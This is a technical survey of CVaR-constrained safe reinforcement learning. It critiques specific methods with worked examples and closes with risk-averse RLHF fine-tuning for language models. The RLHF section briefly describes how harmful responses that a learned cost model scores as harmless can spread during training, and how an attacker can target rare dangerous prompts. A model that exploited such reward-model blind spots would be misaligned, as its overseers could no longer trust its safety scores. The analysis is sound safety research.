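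Suppose an agent has already incurred a cost of 10 and chooses to incur 1 more with probability 0.5. Without discounting, the mean is 10.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the Gaussian CVaR at ε = 0.125 is 11.32. If the probability rises to 0.51, the Gaussian CVaR rises to 11.33, but TRC's prediction falls to 10.88 because m² grows by 0.21 and q by only 0.01. The constraint then pushes the policy towards the costlier action. Kim and Oh do not discuss this problem. It probably matters less in their navigation tasks, where agents spend little time in hazards and so have usually accumulated little cost.

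### What the 1.93-fold improvement measures

Kim and Oh tested TRC on three simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards: a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. They also trained a policy for a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation and ran it on the real machine without further training. They scored the simulated tasks by dividing the total reward by one plus the number of hazard entries. For the Jackal, they reported rewards and crashes separately over ten runs.

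| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Jackal reward | Jackal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 8.3 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 0 of 10 |

The reported improvement of 1.93 times is the average of four ratios between TRC and the second-best method: 1.55, 1.21, 1.06 and 3.91. The 3.91 comes from the Jackal, where CPO crashed in four of its ten runs. The other three ratios average 1.27. The 1.93 figure doesn't measure how much TRC reduces tail cost or how much less training data it needs. Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

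Kim and Oh conclude that TRC met its limit of 0.025 on every task. But they calculated the reported CVaRs, which range from 0.016 to 0.024, by applying the same Gaussian formula to the mean and variance of the hazard entries. Hazard entries cannot be negative, so their true CVaR at ε = 0.125 is at most eight times their mean. Using the published, rounded means, this upper bound is 0.024 for the point robot and 0.016 for the car, both within the limit whatever the distribution. For Doggo and the Jackal the bound is 0.032, so the means alone don't show whether they met the limit. The training constraint also applied to a smooth discounted cost that rises as the robot nears a hazard, rather than to the hazard entries themselves.

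The experiments support TRC's choice of a stable estimate over an exact one. The methods of Chow et al. and Ying et al. estimate CVaR from sampled episodes without a Gaussian assumption, and neither scored above zero on the point or car task. Kim and Oh attribute the low scores to noise in the sampled estimates.

### Reusing old data

TRC throws its episodes away after each update. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2022) keep old episodes in a replay buffer and use them to predict the new policy's reward and cost, so that training needs fewer episodes.

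Older policies chose actions with different probabilities, so their actions have to be reweighted in the predictions. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the policy that collected the data took it with probability 0.2, the action gets a weight of 2. This corrects for the choice of action but not for the states, which still come from older policies. Off-policy TRC therefore also adapts the trust region to keep the new policy close to the data in the buffer.

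Kim and Oh find that the method performs better than TRC trained on old data without correction. They show the gain in sample efficiency as learning curves and give no overall ratio. The method learns more from each episode, but it still assumes normally distributed costs, so its constraint is no closer to the true CVaR.

### Several limits at once

A robot may have to avoid collisions, stay upright and save energy at the same time. Early in training, it may violate several limits so badly that no policy in the trust region satisfies them all. To recover, Kim and colleagues compute one step from all the constraints, a method they call gradient integration. The simplest alternative, reducing one violated cost at a time, can make the others worse.

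Suppose the policy has two parameters. One constraint requires the first parameter to fall by 1, the other requires the second to fall by 1, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.5. Gradient integration first shortens each requirement to 0.5, the most that a single step could achieve. It then finds the smallest change that meets both, which lowers each parameter by 0.5. That change has length 0.71, so the method scales it down to length 0.5, and each parameter falls by about 0.35. Changing the units of one cost would not change the step.

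Kim and colleagues prove that repeated steps of this kind satisfy all constraints in finite time if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin, and that each constraint is a convex function of the policy's parameters. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions reasonable because they are common in related work, but the constraints are generally not convex when the policy is a neural network. The constraint in the theorem is also the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so a policy can satisfy it while its true CVaR exceeds the limit.

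The method, a safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), estimates these two numbers with the quantile critics and multi-step targets from the previous section. It builds the targets backwards from the end of each stored episode. At each step, it discounts the next step's target distribution, adds the observed cost, and mixes in the critic's one-step prediction. It then compresses the result to a fixed number of quantiles to save memory. Kim and colleagues show that critics trained this way converge to the true cost distribution, but the proof requires an infinite number of quantiles.

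SDAC met its limit on all four navigation tasks, which had one constraint and used ε = 0.25. On average, it had 1.78 times fewer violations over training than the second-best method. Off-policy TRC was less safe in most cases, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its lack of distributional critics.

SDAC was tested on two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with limits on body angle, body height and the timing of footsteps. It needed 1.93 times fewer training steps than the second-best method to satisfy all three limits. This figure measures learning speed and matches TRC's only by coincidence. The experiments used ε = 1, which removes the standard deviation from the constraint and leaves only the mean. They are therefore evidence that gradient integration helps with several expected-cost limits, but they don't test it with several tail limits.

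### A trust region on the augmented state

The Gaussian assumption is not necessary. If the threshold ν is fixed and the state includes the accumulated cost, the expected excess E[(Z − ν)₊] is an ordinary expected cost, so CPO's error bound applies to it. H(Z, ν) is never below CVaR, so an upper bound on H is also an upper bound on CVaR.

In *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024) develop CVaR-CPO on this basis. They bound the difference in CVaR-related performance between two policies, reformulate the problem on an augmented state, and use a Lagrangian to find the best update within the trust region. They estimate CVaR from the quantiles of a learned cost distribution. The guarantee is therefore much closer to the true CVaR than TRC's, but in practice it depends on how accurately the critic has learned the tail. Zhang and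 colleagues report that the resulting policies satisfied their constraints and performed comparably to most other safe methods.

### Replacing the tail estimate by a mean–variance bound

Tangri and Calliess object to this reliance on the tail. Their paper, first titled *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, concerns a limit on VaR, but their method, Canary, imposes a condition strong enough for CVaR too. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the cost return, Cantelli's inequality states that

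P(Z ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²) if μ < d.

Requiring the right side to be at most ε gives

μ + √((1 − ε)/ε) · σ ≤ d.

The left side is the distribution-free bound on CVaR from the previous section, so any policy that satisfies this condition has a true CVaR, and hence a VaR, of at most d.

Canary also includes the interaction that TRC misses. It writes the squared cost return as a sum over steps. Without discounting, a cost c after a total of y contributes c² + 2yc, so a cost of 1 after a total of 10 contributes 21, which equals 11² − 10². The policy's state includes y, so CPO's predictions work for the squared cost as well as for the mean.

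Tangri and Calliess then bound how far a single update can exceed the Cantelli condition. The bounded quantity does control the true CVaR, but the bound does not account for errors in the estimated means and advantages. It also contains CPO's factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is infinite for the undiscounted costs (γ = 1) used in their experiments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those experiments.

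The tests used ε = 0.02 and 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. PointGoal is a navigation task, and in IcyLake the agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its average violation rate was at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Safe runs | Reward |
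|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it earned about a third less reward than CVaR-CPO on each. PPO, which had no limit, earned 1321, 69 and 1.0. CVaR-CPO failed in EcoAnt, and it also exceeded its own CVaR limit there. A policy within that limit can exceed d in at most 2% of episodes, and CVaR-CPO's violation rate was higher than that in every run.

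Canary's guarantee explains less of its results than it appears to. At ε = 0.02, the Cantelli condition requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. The median run reached 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, and every run on these two tasks ended up failing the condition. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The observed rates were lower because the real cost distributions were milder than the worst case. Because these runs failed the condition, it does not establish that their true CVaR was within the limit.

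At 6.1 standard deviations, a normal distribution gives a violation rate of around one in a billion, but Tangri and Calliess found the real rate to be about two million times higher. In PointGoal, the real rate was about 30,000 times higher than a normal distribution predicts. TRC's assumption of a normal distribution could therefore be badly wrong on tasks much like those TRC was tested on.

Tangri and Calliess argue against CVaR estimators mainly on statistical grounds. Only the tail episodes contribute to the estimated excess over the VaR, but every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to the mean and variance. In IcyLake, the relative noise of CVaR-CPO's estimates grew as ε shrank, while Canary's stayed flat.

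This advantage depends on the assumption that a few episodes don't dominate the mean and variance. Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Every episode has a cost, so this should be a favorable case for Canary. But 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no episode that costs 100. In those batches, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and the policy appears to satisfy any limit of 1 or more, although its true CVaR at ε = 0.02 is 50.5.

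## Limits on episodes, states, time steps and model responses

The quantity that a CVaR constraint limits varies across papers. The tail can consist of whole episodes, single time steps, possible continuations from one state, or responses from a language model. A policy can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another by a wide margin.

| Where the limit applies | What is random | What a satisfied limit promises |
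|---|---|---|
| Episode | total cost from the start | the worst ε of episodes cost at most d on average |
| Time step | cost of one step, drawn from all steps of all episodes | the worst ε of steps cost at most d on average |
| State | cost still to come from that state and action | the worst ε of continuations cost at most d on average |
| Nested | the next state, evaluated afresh at every step | the mean cost stays within d even if each transition is up to 1/ε times as likely |
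| Long run | cost of one period after the system has settled | the worst ε of periods cost at most d on average |

### Whole episodes and single time steps

Take episodes of ten steps without discounting, where each step costs 0 or 1. Three policies all incur a cost at 10% of their steps. One has exactly one costly step in every episode. Another has a 10% chance of a cost at each step, independently of the other steps. The last has no costs in nine episodes out of ten and ten costly steps in the remaining one. With ε = 0.1:

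| Costly steps | Mean episode cost | CVaR of single steps | CVaR of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent at each step | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |
| All ten, in a tenth of episodes | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Pooling the steps removes the record of which episode each came from, so a per-step limit treats these policies the same. This matters more when harm accumulates, as with wear, radiation or debt, than when each step is a separate nuisance, such as a moment of excessive noise.

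Lee and colleagues use a per-step measure of this kind. They apply CVaR to the occupancy measure and show that this equals the CVaR of the cost at the step where an episode is randomly stopped, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t of stopping at step t.

One reason given for using the per-step measure is that it is sensitive to harm that comes late. Discounting shrinks a late cost in both the expected cost and the episode's CVaR, but the per-step measure approaches the worst cost at any time as ε goes to 0, however late that cost occurs.

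The advantage exists only at very small ε. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every episode has a single cost of 10, at step 500. The random time falls on that step with probability 0.00007, so at ε = 0.05 the per-step CVaR is about 0.013. If the same cost came at the start, the CVaR would be 2. The late cost is therefore discounted by γ^500, as in an ordinary discounted sum. The CVaR reaches the full cost of 10 only if ε is below 0.00007.

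The practical reason is stronger. For a fixed threshold ν, the learner can subtract

λ · (ν + (c − ν)₊/ε − d)

from the reward at every step, where c is the cost of that step. The policy doesn't need the accumulated cost as an input, and the penalty arrives as soon as the agent incurs the cost, so any standard algorithm can train the policy.

A per-step limit also implies a loose limit on episodes. The amount by which ten costs together exceed 10ν is never more than the sum of the amounts by which each exceeds ν. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then implies that the episode's CVaR is at most ten times the per-step CVaR, or 1/(1 − γ) times with discounting. This bound is exact for the policy with clustered costs and ten times too high for the policy with one cost per episode. A per-step limit of 0.5 would therefore guarantee an episode CVaR of at most 5, but it would reject all three policies,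 including the two that meet the episode limit.

### Experiments with the per-step limit

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two groups of simulated tasks, with ε = 0.3 and PPO as the underlying algorithm. The simulator is deterministic, so they added noise to every action with a standard deviation of 5% of the action range. In the navigation tasks, a point robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step that breaks a rule, and the limit is 0. The baseline is PPO with no constraint. The figures are means over the last ten evaluation episodes.

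| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, per-step CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, per-step CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents broke no rules in these episodes. Where the constraint reduced reward, the loss ranged from about a third on Circle to nearly nine tenths on Button. On Push, the constrained agent earned more than PPO, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a constraint can guide an agent toward good behavior. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so PPO must have stopped at a poor policy on Push.

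These results are not evidence for using CVaR instead of the mean, because both constraints permit exactly the same policies when costs are 0 or 1 and the limit is 0. Whatever ε is, a policy then satisfies the CVaR constraint only if its probability of incurring a cost of 1 is zero, and setting ε = 1 gives the expected-cost constraint.

The second group of tasks suits the measure better because it constrains speed, which is naturally a per-step quantity, since its sum over an episode is roughly the distance covered. Four simulated robots had to move forward while keeping the CVaR of their velocity below a threshold, which the benchmark sets at half the top speed of a PPO agent. The learned ν settled near the 70th percentile of the velocities in 100 test episodes, as it should at ε = 0.3. Reaching that point took up to 18 million steps and carefully tuned step sizes.

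The limit on the CVaR of speed is still weaker than a limit on speed itself. For example, a robot that travels 10% above the threshold for a quarter of the time and at half the threshold otherwise has a CVaR equal to the threshold. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with an expected-cost limit or an episode-level CVaR limit, so their experiments show that it can be trained but not that its choice of where to apply CVaR is better.

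### A fresh limit at every state

WCSAC's limit, as Yang and colleagues define it, applies at every time step and covers only future costs. From each visited state and action, the average cost of the worst fraction ε of continuations must be at most d. If d = 10 and a robot has already incurred a cost of 9, the CVaR of its remaining cost may still be as high as 10.

In rare states, however, the state-level limit is much stricter than an episode-level one. Suppose one episode in a thousand reaches a state where a cost of 40 is certain, and the other episodes have no cost. The episode's CVaR at ε = 0.05 is then only 40 × 0.001/0.05 = 0.8, but the cost in that state exceeds the state-level limit of 10. If the state is unavoidable, no policy can satisfy the limit. A user might still want this strictness, for instance to protect passengers who board halfway through a journey.

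Even if the CVaR limit holds in every starting state, it may not hold for all episodes taken together. Let ε = 0.1 and d = 5. Half the episodes start in a state where the cost is always 5. The rest start in a state where the cost is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. CVaR is 5 in both states, so each meets the limit. Across all episodes, 2.5% cost 10, and the worst tenth consists of these and episodes that cost 5. Its average cost is 6.25, which is above the limit.

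If costs are non-negative and each state's CVaR is at most d, the CVaR over all episodes can exceed d but is at most 2d. Each state's expected excess over d is at most εd, so the expected excess over all episodes is also at most εd. Setting ν = d in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then gives the bound of 2d.

No such bound holds if the limit applies only to an average over states. Suppose one starting state in ten always leads to a cost of 10, and the others always lead to no cost. The average of the states' CVaRs is 1, but the CVaR over all episodes at ε = 0.1 is 10. WCSAC trains its multiplier on such an average, taken over replayed states.

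Replayed states also come from the middle and end of episodes, where less cost remains. If an episode has 20 steps that each cost 1, the undiscounted remaining cost falls from 20 at the first step to 1 at the last, and averages 10.5. With a cost limit of 10.5, a multiplier trained on that average would stop rising even though every episode costs 20. Yang and colleagues evaluate their finished agents on the worst whole episodes. The training constraint doesn't imply good results on those episodes, so such results are an empirical finding about those agents.

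### Nested and long-run CVaR

A nested CVaR applies the measure at every step. The value of a state is the current step's cost plus the CVaR of the nested value over possible next states. Lee and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński for this approach. When the nested CVaR is the objective, it has a backward recursion on the original state, so dynamic programming works and the plan that is best at the start of an episode remains best at every later step.

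Nested CVaR is hard to interpret. For the three ten-step policies, its value at ε = 0.1 is 1, 10 and 10. The policy with independent costs scores as badly as the one with clustered costs, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step has a cost of 1 and the recursion adds up ten of these. Under the policy with independent costs, an episode with a total cost of 10 has a probability of one in ten billion.

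Nested CVaR is usually more cautious than episode-level CVaR, but it isn't an upper bound on it. In the example with two starting states, both states have the value 5, so the nested CVaR is 5, while the episode-level CVaR is 6.25.

The nested limit is easiest to interpret as robustness to a wrong model. It allows the probability of every transition to be up to 1/ε times what the model predicts, while the episode-level limit allows that factor only once for the whole episode. With ε = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, the nested limit's guarantee on the mean cost holds for any episode length, even if transitions are up to 10% more likely than in the simulator.

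Some systems run continuously and have no natural episodes. For such systems, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimize the CVaR of the cost of a single period after the system has reached a steady state, without discounting. Their examples are machine replacement and energy storage. CVaR is the objective here rather than a constraint. As they point out, this measure does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them.

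The algorithm has the advantage of learning from one unbroken run. After each period, it raises its VaR estimate if the cost exceeded that estimate and lowers it otherwise. It then updates its estimate of the chosen action's value and shifts the policy slightly towards the actions with the best estimated values. Once the VaR is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average-cost problem, with no accumulated total in the state. The difficulty is that each policy change also changes the steady state and therefore the VaR.

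Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates track the policy as it changes. Their convergence result for the policy is weaker because it assumes that the policy comes close enough to a suitable local optimum late enough in training. In their experiments, the method ended closer to the optimal CVaR on average than RED, an earlier algorithm.

### Language models: prompts, responses or both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. A reward model, trained on human comparisons of responses, scores each response, and the language model learns to produce responses that score higher. Safety-oriented versions add a cost model that scores harmfulness. This setup fits the present framework if each response is treated as a one-step episode. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the cost model's score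 is the cost.

Both the prompt and the model's response are random, so the tail can be taken over prompts, responses, or both. Suppose the cost function assigns 10 to a harmful response and 0 to any other, and ε = 0.05.

| Where the harm occurs | Average of each prompt's CVaR | CVaR over prompts of the mean cost | CVaR over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of prompts always get a harmful response | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
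| Every prompt gets a harmful response 5% of the time | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

The average of each prompt's CVaR barely reflects harm that is concentrated in a few prompts, and the CVaR of the prompts' means barely reflects harm that any prompt can trigger. The CVaR over all responses is at least as large as either, so a limit on it also holds for both. It still depends on the mix of prompts, however. In the first row, an attacker who sends only the dangerous prompts gets a harmful response every time.

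None of these measures covers a whole conversation. When responses are pooled, ten harmful responses in one conversation count the same as one in each of ten conversations, as in the ten-step example.

### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) brought CVaR into RLHF. Its method, RA-RLHF, trains on the sampled responses with the lowest rewards. It maximizes their average reward but sets no limit on it.

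Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write RA-RLHF's objective as the average over prompts of each prompt's CVaR, the first measure in the table above. To match this formula, an implementation must rank several responses to the same prompt against each other. If it ranks responses to many prompts in one list, the tail will contain mostly responses to difficult prompts.

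RA-RLHF needs a separate model for every ε. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes ε as an input, so a user can change how cautious it is after training. A second network predicts a threshold ν for each prompt and ε. They train both networks with the gradients of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A third, small network uses ε to mix five sets of adjustments to the language model's parameters.

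This method also optimizes the tail without constraining it. It computes the tail from the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, so a harmless response can be in the tail because the original model is unlikely to produce it.

The main tests use Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. Training covers ε from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, and the tests use values in between. On a task of avoiding harmful answers, the results are tail averages over five training runs. The score is the negative of the learned cost, so higher is better.

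| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| No fine-tuning, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| RA-RLHF trained at ε = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at ε = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested ε | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on a smaller tail clearly improved the worst answers, and the single conditioned model came close to models trained for each ε. But the RA-RLHF model trained at 0.1 did almost as well at both levels, so on this task there was little need for an adjustable ε.

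The stronger case for adjusting it comes from a task of writing positive film reviews, where the score is the probability a classifier assigns to the review being positive. At ε = 0.8, the RA-RLHF model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, while the model trained at 0.8 scored 0.91.

Some of the film-review figures can't be right, however. For the model trained at ε = 0.9, the reported average is 0.69 over the worst 60% of responses and 0.89 over the worst 80%. The responses between those two cutoffs would then average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Noise could explain this if each ε had its own test sample. The standard deviations for the model without fine-tuning also agree to two decimals on all three tasks, although the tasks use different scales, which suggests an error in the table. The small differences between methods are therefore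 weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The smallest tail fraction in these tests is 0.1. If one response in a thousand is catastrophic, such responses make up only 1% of that tail. The experiments therefore test the worse responses in general and provide little evidence about the rare disasters that motivate the method.

### Comparing the whole distribution with a reference model

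Safe RLHF, by Josef Dai and colleagues, limits the average cost of the responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average gives no guarantee about the tail, and propose a constraint on the whole cost distribution, taken over prompts and responses together. They aim for first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that at every cost level, the new model should be no more likely to exceed that level than a reference model, normally the model before RLHF.

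If dominance holds, every quantile of the new model's cost is no higher than the same quantile of the reference model's cost. The new model's CVaR is then no higher at any ε, and the user doesn't need to choose ε or d. But this guarantee is only relative to the reference model, so if that model's worst responses are terrible, the new model's may be equally terrible.

The method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), measures how far the new model's cost is below the reference model's at each quantile, counts the gap as zero where the new model is worse, and requires the average gap to be at least κ. This constraint does not enforce dominance itself, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive average does not certify it.

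The omission can be serious. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 5, while the new model's responses have a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 1000 with probability 0.01. The average positive gap is 4.95, so the new model passes for any κ up to 4.95. But its mean cost is 10, double the reference model's, which would violate even an expected-cost limit of 5. Its CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 200, compared with 5 for the reference model.

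Chittepu and colleagues also allow more weight on the upper quantiles, and prove that dominance with suitable weights controls a broad family of risk measures, including CVaR. The weights do not fix the constraint used in training. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the average positive gap in the example is still 4. Where the new model is worse than the reference model, a small improvement leaves the gap at zero, so the exact constraint provides no training signal for that improvement. RAD's smoothed version of the gap may restore some of that signal.

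A constraint that matched the aim would limit the sum of the gaps where the new model is worse to zero or a small tolerance.

Chittepu and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. They report that models trained with RAD gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and the reference model, with competitive helpfulness. Their responses were also less harmful on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Given the example above, these results are better read as evidence about the trained models than as a consequence of the constraint.

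### When the cost model is wrong in the tail

All of these methods measure harm with a learned model, so any claim about the tail applies only to the model's scores. If the scores have a mean absolute error of e, the CVaR can be wrong by up to e/ε. At ε = 0.05, a mean absolute error of 0.1 can shift the CVaR by 2.

The direction of the shift depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1% of responses are of a harmful type that the cost model scores at 0 but should score at 10. If all other responses are harmless, the measured CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 0 and the true CVaR is 2. Tail-focused training does nothing to reduce these harmful responses because they never enter the measured tail. If training makes them more common because they earn reward without a penalty, the true CVaR reaches 10 once they make up 5% of responses, while the measured CVaR stays at 0.

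Random errors have the opposite effect. If every response is harmless but the scores contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean score is still about 0, while the CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 2.06. The noise averages out under an expected-cost limit but not under a CVaR limit, because CVaR averages only the highest 5% of scores. Training then pushes the language model away from harmless responses that scored too high by chance.

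The size of extreme costs is especially uncertain when a cost model learns from pairwise comparisons. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a response whose cost is 5 higher than another's is judged more harmful 99.3% of the time, and one whose cost is 10 higher, 99.995% of the time. With a difference of 5, there is about an even chance that a hundred comparisons contain no contrary judgment, so the data can look the same as with a difference of 10, even though CVaR depends on which is correct. True stochastic dominance would avoid this problem because stretching the cost scale doesn't change the order of responses, but RAD's average gap does depend on the scale.

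Liu and colleagues describe their reliance on learned scores as a limitation, and also use a separate language model to compare the safety of responses. On the harmlessness task, the models trained at the tested values of ε won 52% to 57% of comparisons with the conditioned model. This reduces the dependence on one cost model, but a win rate measures which model is usually safer, not how harmful each model's worst responses are. To measure that directly, they suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores.

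## How many episodes the tail needs

Even with an exact cost signal, the learner has to estimate CVaR from sampled episodes, and only about εN of N episodes lie in the tail. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the standard gradient method discards 95% of its episodes when CVaR is the objective and ε is 0.05.

### The variance of a CVaR estimate

For a fixed threshold ν, the estimate of H is ν plus the average of N independent terms (Zᵢ − ν)₊/ε, so its variance is Var[(Z − ν)₊]/(ε²N). Learners often fit ν to the same batch, but in large samples this changes little if the VaR is the only minimizer. H is then either flat at its minimum, so a small error in ν hardly matters, or has a kink there, and the fitted ν usually lands on the VaR itself. With v for the VaR,

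variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ Var[(Z − v)₊]/(ε²N).

Halving ε usually doesn't quadruple this variance, because fewer episodes then have any excess. Suppose the cost is continuous, and the excess over v has mean e and standard deviation s among the tail episodes. The variance becomes

(s² + (1 − ε)e²)/(εN).

The s² part is the usual variance of an average over εN episodes. The e² part arises because the number of episodes beyond v varies between batches. If the cost is exponentially distributed with mean 1, then e and s are both 1 at every ε. At ε = 0.05 the variance is 39/N, compared with 1/N for the mean cost, so estimating CVaR to the same absolute precision takes 39 times as many episodes.

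### One catastrophe in a thousand episodes

Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, and let ε = 0.01. The VaR is 0 and the CVaR is 0.001 × 100/0.01 = 10. The variance of the excess over the VaR is 9.99, so the CVaR estimate from N episodes has a variance of 9.99/(0.01²N), or about 100,000/N.

| Episodes | Chance of no catastrophe | Standard error of the CVaR estimate |
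|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 32 |
| 1000 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 1 |

In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so a learner that averages this tail will estimate either 0 or 100, never anything near 10.

The mean is no easier to estimate here, because both it and CVaR depend entirely on how often the catastrophe happens. With 100,000 episodes, the estimate of the mean, which is 0.1, has a standard error of 0.01, the same 10% relative error as CVaR.

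If every episode also incurs an ordinary cost of 10, the mean rises to 10.1 and the CVaR to 20. Ten episodes are then enough to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10%, while the CVaR still needs about 25,000 for the same relative precision. The mean is easy to estimate only because catastrophes now make up just 1% of it, which is also why a limit on the mean would do little to prevent them.

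### When the tail of a batch is empty

Suppose the limit in the original example is d = 5, so the policy's CVaR exceeds it by 5. Each update uses 100 episodes, with ν at the VaR of 0. If a batch has no catastrophe, the estimate is 0, and the trajectory algorithm of Chow and colleagues lowers λ by 5 step sizes. If it has one, the estimate is 100, and λ rises by 95 step sizes. On average, λ correctly rises by 5 step sizes per batch, but nine updates out of ten lower it.

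A batch without a catastrophe also adds no penalty to the policy update, however large λ is, because no episode has any excess. The policy then moves only towards higher reward, and if risky behavior earns more, catastrophes become more likely. When one occurs at λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.1 × 100/0.01 = 1000, equal to the total reward of a hundred episodes that earn 10 each. The update lowers the probability of every action in that episode, including the many that did not contribute to the catastrophe.

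If λ has already fallen to zero, the catastrophe raises λ but leaves the policy unchanged, because the policy step uses the old value. The policy responds only if another catastrophe occurs before λ returns to zero, which takes 19 batches without a catastrophe. There is about a 15% chance that no catastrophe occurs in that time.

Noise can also make training too cautious. A policy with a catastrophe probability of 0.0004 has a CVaR of 4, which is within the limit. Its λ should fall by one step size per batch on average, but λ can't go below zero, so some of the decreases are lost. If the policy stays fixed, λ is above zero in about four out of five batches even though the policy complies. Smaller steps for λ reduce these swings but also slow the response to a real violation.

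Keswani and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a batch is never below its mean cost, so with the same limit, λ rises faster during violations and falls more slowly otherwise than it would under a mean-cost constraint. When a batch has no cost, both are zero and λ falls equally fast under either constraint.

### Blindness to success

When CVaR is the objective, scarce data can halt learning altogether. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied agents that maximize the average return of their worst episodes. The standard method updates the policy using only the fraction ε of the batch with the lowest returns, so it ignores what the agent did in its best episodes, a problem they call "blindness to success".

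Their example is a maze with a short and a long route to a target worth 16 points. A guard watches the short route in 20% of episodes and demands a payment that is exponentially distributed with mean 32. The payment averages 6.4 over all crossings, but about 76 over the worst 5%. The short route therefore has the better average return, while the long route has the better CVaR. In a typical batch, though, the worst 5% of episodes are ones where the agent met the guard or never reached the target. The algorithm drops any episode where the agent took the long route, because its return was better than these. Mead and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish good returns due to better actions from those due to luck.

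The gradient can also be zero. It weights each tail episode by the gap between its return and the VaR, so if all returns in the tail are equal, every weight is zero. In the maze, as many as 90% of a standard agent's episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low return. With no gradient, the policy doesn't change, and the next batch comes from the same distribution.

Greenberg and colleagues calculate how unlikely the gradient is to reappear once it has vanished. Suppose a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, the tail fraction ε is 0.05 and a batch has 400 episodes. The gradient reappears only if about 20 or fewer episodes in the batch have that return, and the expected number is 100. The probability that this happens even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. This result applies only when the lowest returns are exactly equal. Small differences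 would restore a gradient, but it might only teach the agent to fail with a slightly higher return.

### What changes under a constraint

A CVaR-constrained learner still uses every episode for the reward part of its gradient, and only the cost part is short of data. It can therefore learn from successful episodes how to reach the target, which removes much of the blindness to success but doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the safe route. If the short route earns more, every batch pushes the policy towards it, and only the few batches with costly episodes push it away.

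Flat tails remain a problem too. Suppose a crash ends an episode with a cost of 10, a quarter of episodes end that way and the rest cost nothing. With ε = 0.05, the VaR and the CVaR are both 10. Cutting the crash rate from 25% to 24% would leave the CVaR at 10, and with ν at the VaR no episode has an excess to penalize. If d = 5, λ keeps rising, but it multiplies a penalty of zero. (In practice ν fluctuates around the VaR, which leaves a faint penalty.)

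Keeping ν at or below d avoids this without excluding any acceptable policy. At ν = 5, each crash has an excess of 5 and a penalty of 100λ.

### Bounds for a fixed policy

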